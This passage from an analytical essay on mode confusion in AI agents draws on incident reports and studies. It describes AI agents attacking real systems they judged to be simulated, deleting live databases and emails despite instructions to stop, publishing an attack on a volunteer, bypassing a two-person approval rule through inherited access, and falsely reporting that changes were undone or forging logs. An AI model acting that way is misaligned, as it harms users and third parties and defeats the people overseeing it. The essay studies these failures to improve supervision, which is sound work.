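- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four runs, eventually identified its target as a real system and continued. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
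- **Claude Mythos 5** noted early on that what it was planning would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026, which was correct.
- **An internal research model** treated the systems it reached as simulated for most of its run, then concluded that one of them was real and stopped.

Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt's false statement supports this. Sealed exercises often include realistic details, so a model told it is in one has some reason to treat a realistic target as simulated. But Anthropic is judging its own models, and it concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. It has asked METR, an independent evaluation organization, to review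 the incidents.

The three models are also too few to show that newer models handle this better, as Anthropic acknowledges. The models faced different exercises, and some exercises may have given clearer evidence that a target was real.

### When people check

Users usually have to decide when to check an agent's work. In their first study, Zhou and colleagues had eight people use agents for five tasks, such as booking travel, copying invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking video game. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to take over at any moment still left them unsure when to check. One said that checking every step would be worse than doing the task without the agent.

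When participants found an error, most read through the history from the beginning to find where the agent had gone wrong, corrected that step, and had the agent redo what came after it. Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to build a model that places checks where they should minimize total task time.

A simple calculation shows why the spacing matters. Suppose each step has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error in a task of n steps is:

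1 − 0.98ⁿ

Over 30 steps, the chance of at least one error is about 45 percent, and a user who checks only at the end may have to redo nearly everything. If the user checks every ten steps, each block has an 18 percent chance of containing an error, and the user never has to redo more than ten steps. Checking after every step would limit the damage further but would take up most of the time the agent saves.

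Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, both with the intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. This is good evidence that checking only at the end wastes time, but weaker evidence about safety. A schedule that minimizes time works only if the user can redo a bad step, and nobody can recover a database after its only copy is deleted. To prevent severe failures, it makes more sense to check before every action that cannot be undone, however unlikely an error is at that point.

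A check also helps only if the user thinks about it. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without scrutiny. If an agent asks for approval 200 times and one request is dangerous, the user learns from the other 199 that approving is safe. Normal takeoffs reinforced the pilots' mistaken belief about the throttles in the same way.

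Collections of incidents cannot show how often users approve requests automatically, since they leave out the approvals that did no harm. The main results from the 48 participants, time saved and stated preference, do not show which kinds of error people miss. The clearest measurement of lapsed supervision in Wang and colleagues' collection comes from a fatal Tesla crash, in which the driver had kept his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, despite 13 warnings.

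### Are severe failures harder to see?

Confusion about agents may plausibly be least visible when it matters most, but the evidence supports only part of this. Wang and colleagues examined 695 reported incidents from two public databases and sorted them by how much the system did on its own. In low-autonomy cases the user took part in each of the system's contributions, while in high-autonomy cases the system took the lead. One incident could involve several types of failure.

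| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The user could not see what the system was doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| The problem was visible, but too late to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over control failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
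| Nobody could repair the damage | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

The largest difference is in when users noticed the problem. Users of more autonomous systems often noticed it only when it was too late to prevent the consequences, as when an agent deletes a database in nine seconds. Errors went unnoticed in a smaller share of high-autonomy cases than of low-autonomy ones. Many of the low-autonomy cases were false statements in a document or a chatbot's answer, which can look correct for a long time.

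These figures describe what people reported, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences in size. The collection covers chatbots, voice assistants and cars as well as agents in the narrower sense. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 database entries that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the true total.

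Autonomy is also distinct from severity. Researchers would need to know about mild cases to find out whether severe confusion is harder to see than mild confusion, but Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the system caused no failure or harm. Aviation researchers got around this problem by staging events in simulators and asking pilots about surprises that ended well, but there is no equivalent yet for agents.

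The cases suggest that an operator's false belief can stay hidden until it leads to obvious harm, because nothing tests it before then. Lemkin's mistaken belief that he had two databases went unnoticed until the agent did something destructive, and the PocketOS token looked like an ordinary domain credential until the agent used the token's other powers.

Harm can go unnoticed when it falls on someone else or looks like success. The organizations affected by Anthropic's tests had not noticed. *What Breaks When LLMs Code* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose an expensive database and duplicated other services. Everything worked, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

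The escalation principle also applies to agents, because a user who has just lost data must work out what happened, stop further damage and find a way to recover, all at once. Many users will ask the agent for help, so it is important that its answers are right.

### Asking the agent

A user can ask an AI agent what it has done, what it plans to do next, which files it can reach and whether it is connected to the live database. An autopilot cannot answer such questions. The captain at Nagoya apparently wondered aloud whether his aircraft was in land mode, and no system in the cockpit could reply in a sentence. If the agent's answers were reliable, the user would not need a list of modes or a mental model learned in advance, and mode confusion would be easier to clear up with an agent than with an airliner.

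Sometimes the answers are right. When Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether it had deleted the database during the freeze, it correctly replied that it had, and gave the number of records. SaaStr accuses the agent of first trying to conceal the deletion, while Wang and colleagues say it reported itself.

The same agent's statement about recovery was false, but it sounded no less certain. Replit's current public guide, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, lists connected databases among the things a checkpoint saves. SaaStr writes that the agent did not have access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent therefore had no information on the system it was describing, and nothing in its reply indicated this.

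Agents also give false reports of their own actions. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues that users had posted on GitHub about 13 AI models and coding tools, and confirmed 547 as safety failures. In 86 of these, the agent claimed without support to have done or investigated something, and in 53 it produced forged evidence, such as a fake log. An issue can fall into both categories, so together they account for between 16 and 25 percent of the failures. Al Hasan and Biswas use words like "deception" but stress that they mean the pattern of output, not an intention.

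In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing anything existing. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. A developer who relied on that report would have looked for the fault somewhere else.

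These counts do not measure how often agents' reports are false. People rarely complain about an accurate report, so the true rate could be much lower. But users can complain only about the false reports they discover. The pilot surveys had the same weakness.

An agent can falsely report success because it has lost track of its own task. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents by freezing a task just before a point where errors were likely and asking for the next step. In one example, an agent had messaged one employee about his password and then had to message a second. It failed to open the second conversation, and the screen still showed the first, but it carried on as if it had succeeded and sent the second employee's password to the first employee. If a user had asked at that moment whom it was writing to, it might well have named the wrong person. Models have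 improved since 2025, but the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that models can still dismiss good evidence about their surroundings.

Those incidents also show a problem that better models would not solve. If Anthropic's staff had asked a model whether it was in a simulation, it would probably have said yes because they had told it so, and the answer would have seemed to confirm their mistaken belief. The Royal Majesty's radar map misled its officers in the same way.

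An agent's account of its motives deserves the least trust. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and SaaStr, in its account of the deletion, wrote that the agent "panicked" after seeing empty results from the database. The empty results may well have played a part, but the agent wrote this explanation afterward, in reply to Lemkin's questions. Lemkin also had the agent rate the damage, and it gave itself 95 out of 100 on no defined scale.

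The reasoning text a model writes before it acts can reveal a problem in time to stop it. Mythos 5 described the danger of its plan in its reasoning text early in the run, and a person or program monitoring that text live could have stopped the run to check the connection. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. But reasoning text can leave things out, so a lack of warnings is only weak evidence that a run is safe.

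An agent's answer is therefore most useful when it tells the user where to look. The user can count the database records, compare the files directly or try the rollback, as Lemkin did. It also helps if the information comes from software the agent cannot alter, since some agents have produced fake logs.

### Incidents that mode confusion does not explain

A useful test for whether mode confusion caused an incident is whether the people in charge would have acted differently if they had known the true state of the system. Other explanations fit several of the cases better.

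| Incident | Main explanation | Part played by mode confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Agent ignored instructions and could reach live data | Large: the user thought the live data was separate |
| PocketOS deletion | Token gave far more access than its purpose required | Some: nobody seems to have known what the token allowed |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Test machines had internet access | Large: staff thought the environment was sealed |
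| Mass deletion of emails | Commands to stop had no effect | Little: the user saw what was happening |
| Password sent to the wrong person, in a test | Capability failure | None on the user's side |
| Post attacking a volunteer | Misdirected goal | Little |

According to Wang and colleagues, an alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete messages from her Gmail inbox and repeatedly told it to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the program, and more than 200 emails were permanently lost. Her only misreading was to expect the agent to obey her commands. She understood what it was doing, so a clearer display would not have helped.

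The attack on the volunteer is the best example of a misdirected goal, because the agent somehow went from contributing code to attacking the person who refused it. After the maintainer of a software project rejected the agent's code because an AI had written it, the agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. It had the access it needed to write online, and there is no sign that anyone had mistaken its permissions or its environment.

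Poor access limits are behind many of the worst cases. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, it had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The engineer might have been more careful if they had known about the inherited access, but the approval rule existed so that safety would not depend on one person's care.

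Failure to follow instructions is the most common type in Al Hasan and Biswas's data, with 221 of the 547 issues, and in 89 the agent lost track of the state of its task or of limits set earlier. These are capability failures, and they can harm even a user who knows that an agent sometimes ignores instructions, as happened to Lemkin on July 20. Mode confusion occurs when the user treats an instruction as a technical block on the agent's actions and takes risks that only such a block would justify.

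The four Opus 4.7 runs are the hardest to classify. The model had identified the target as real in its reasoning text, so a false belief about the environment cannot explain why it continued. In two runs it misread its permission, wrongly reasoning that the exercise included the real company. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly set out which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Anthropic gives this misreading as the explanation for every run in which a model recognized a real system and continued, but its descriptions of the individual runs report that reasoning in only two of the four. For the other two, misplaced persistence in pursuing the goal is at least as likely an explanation.
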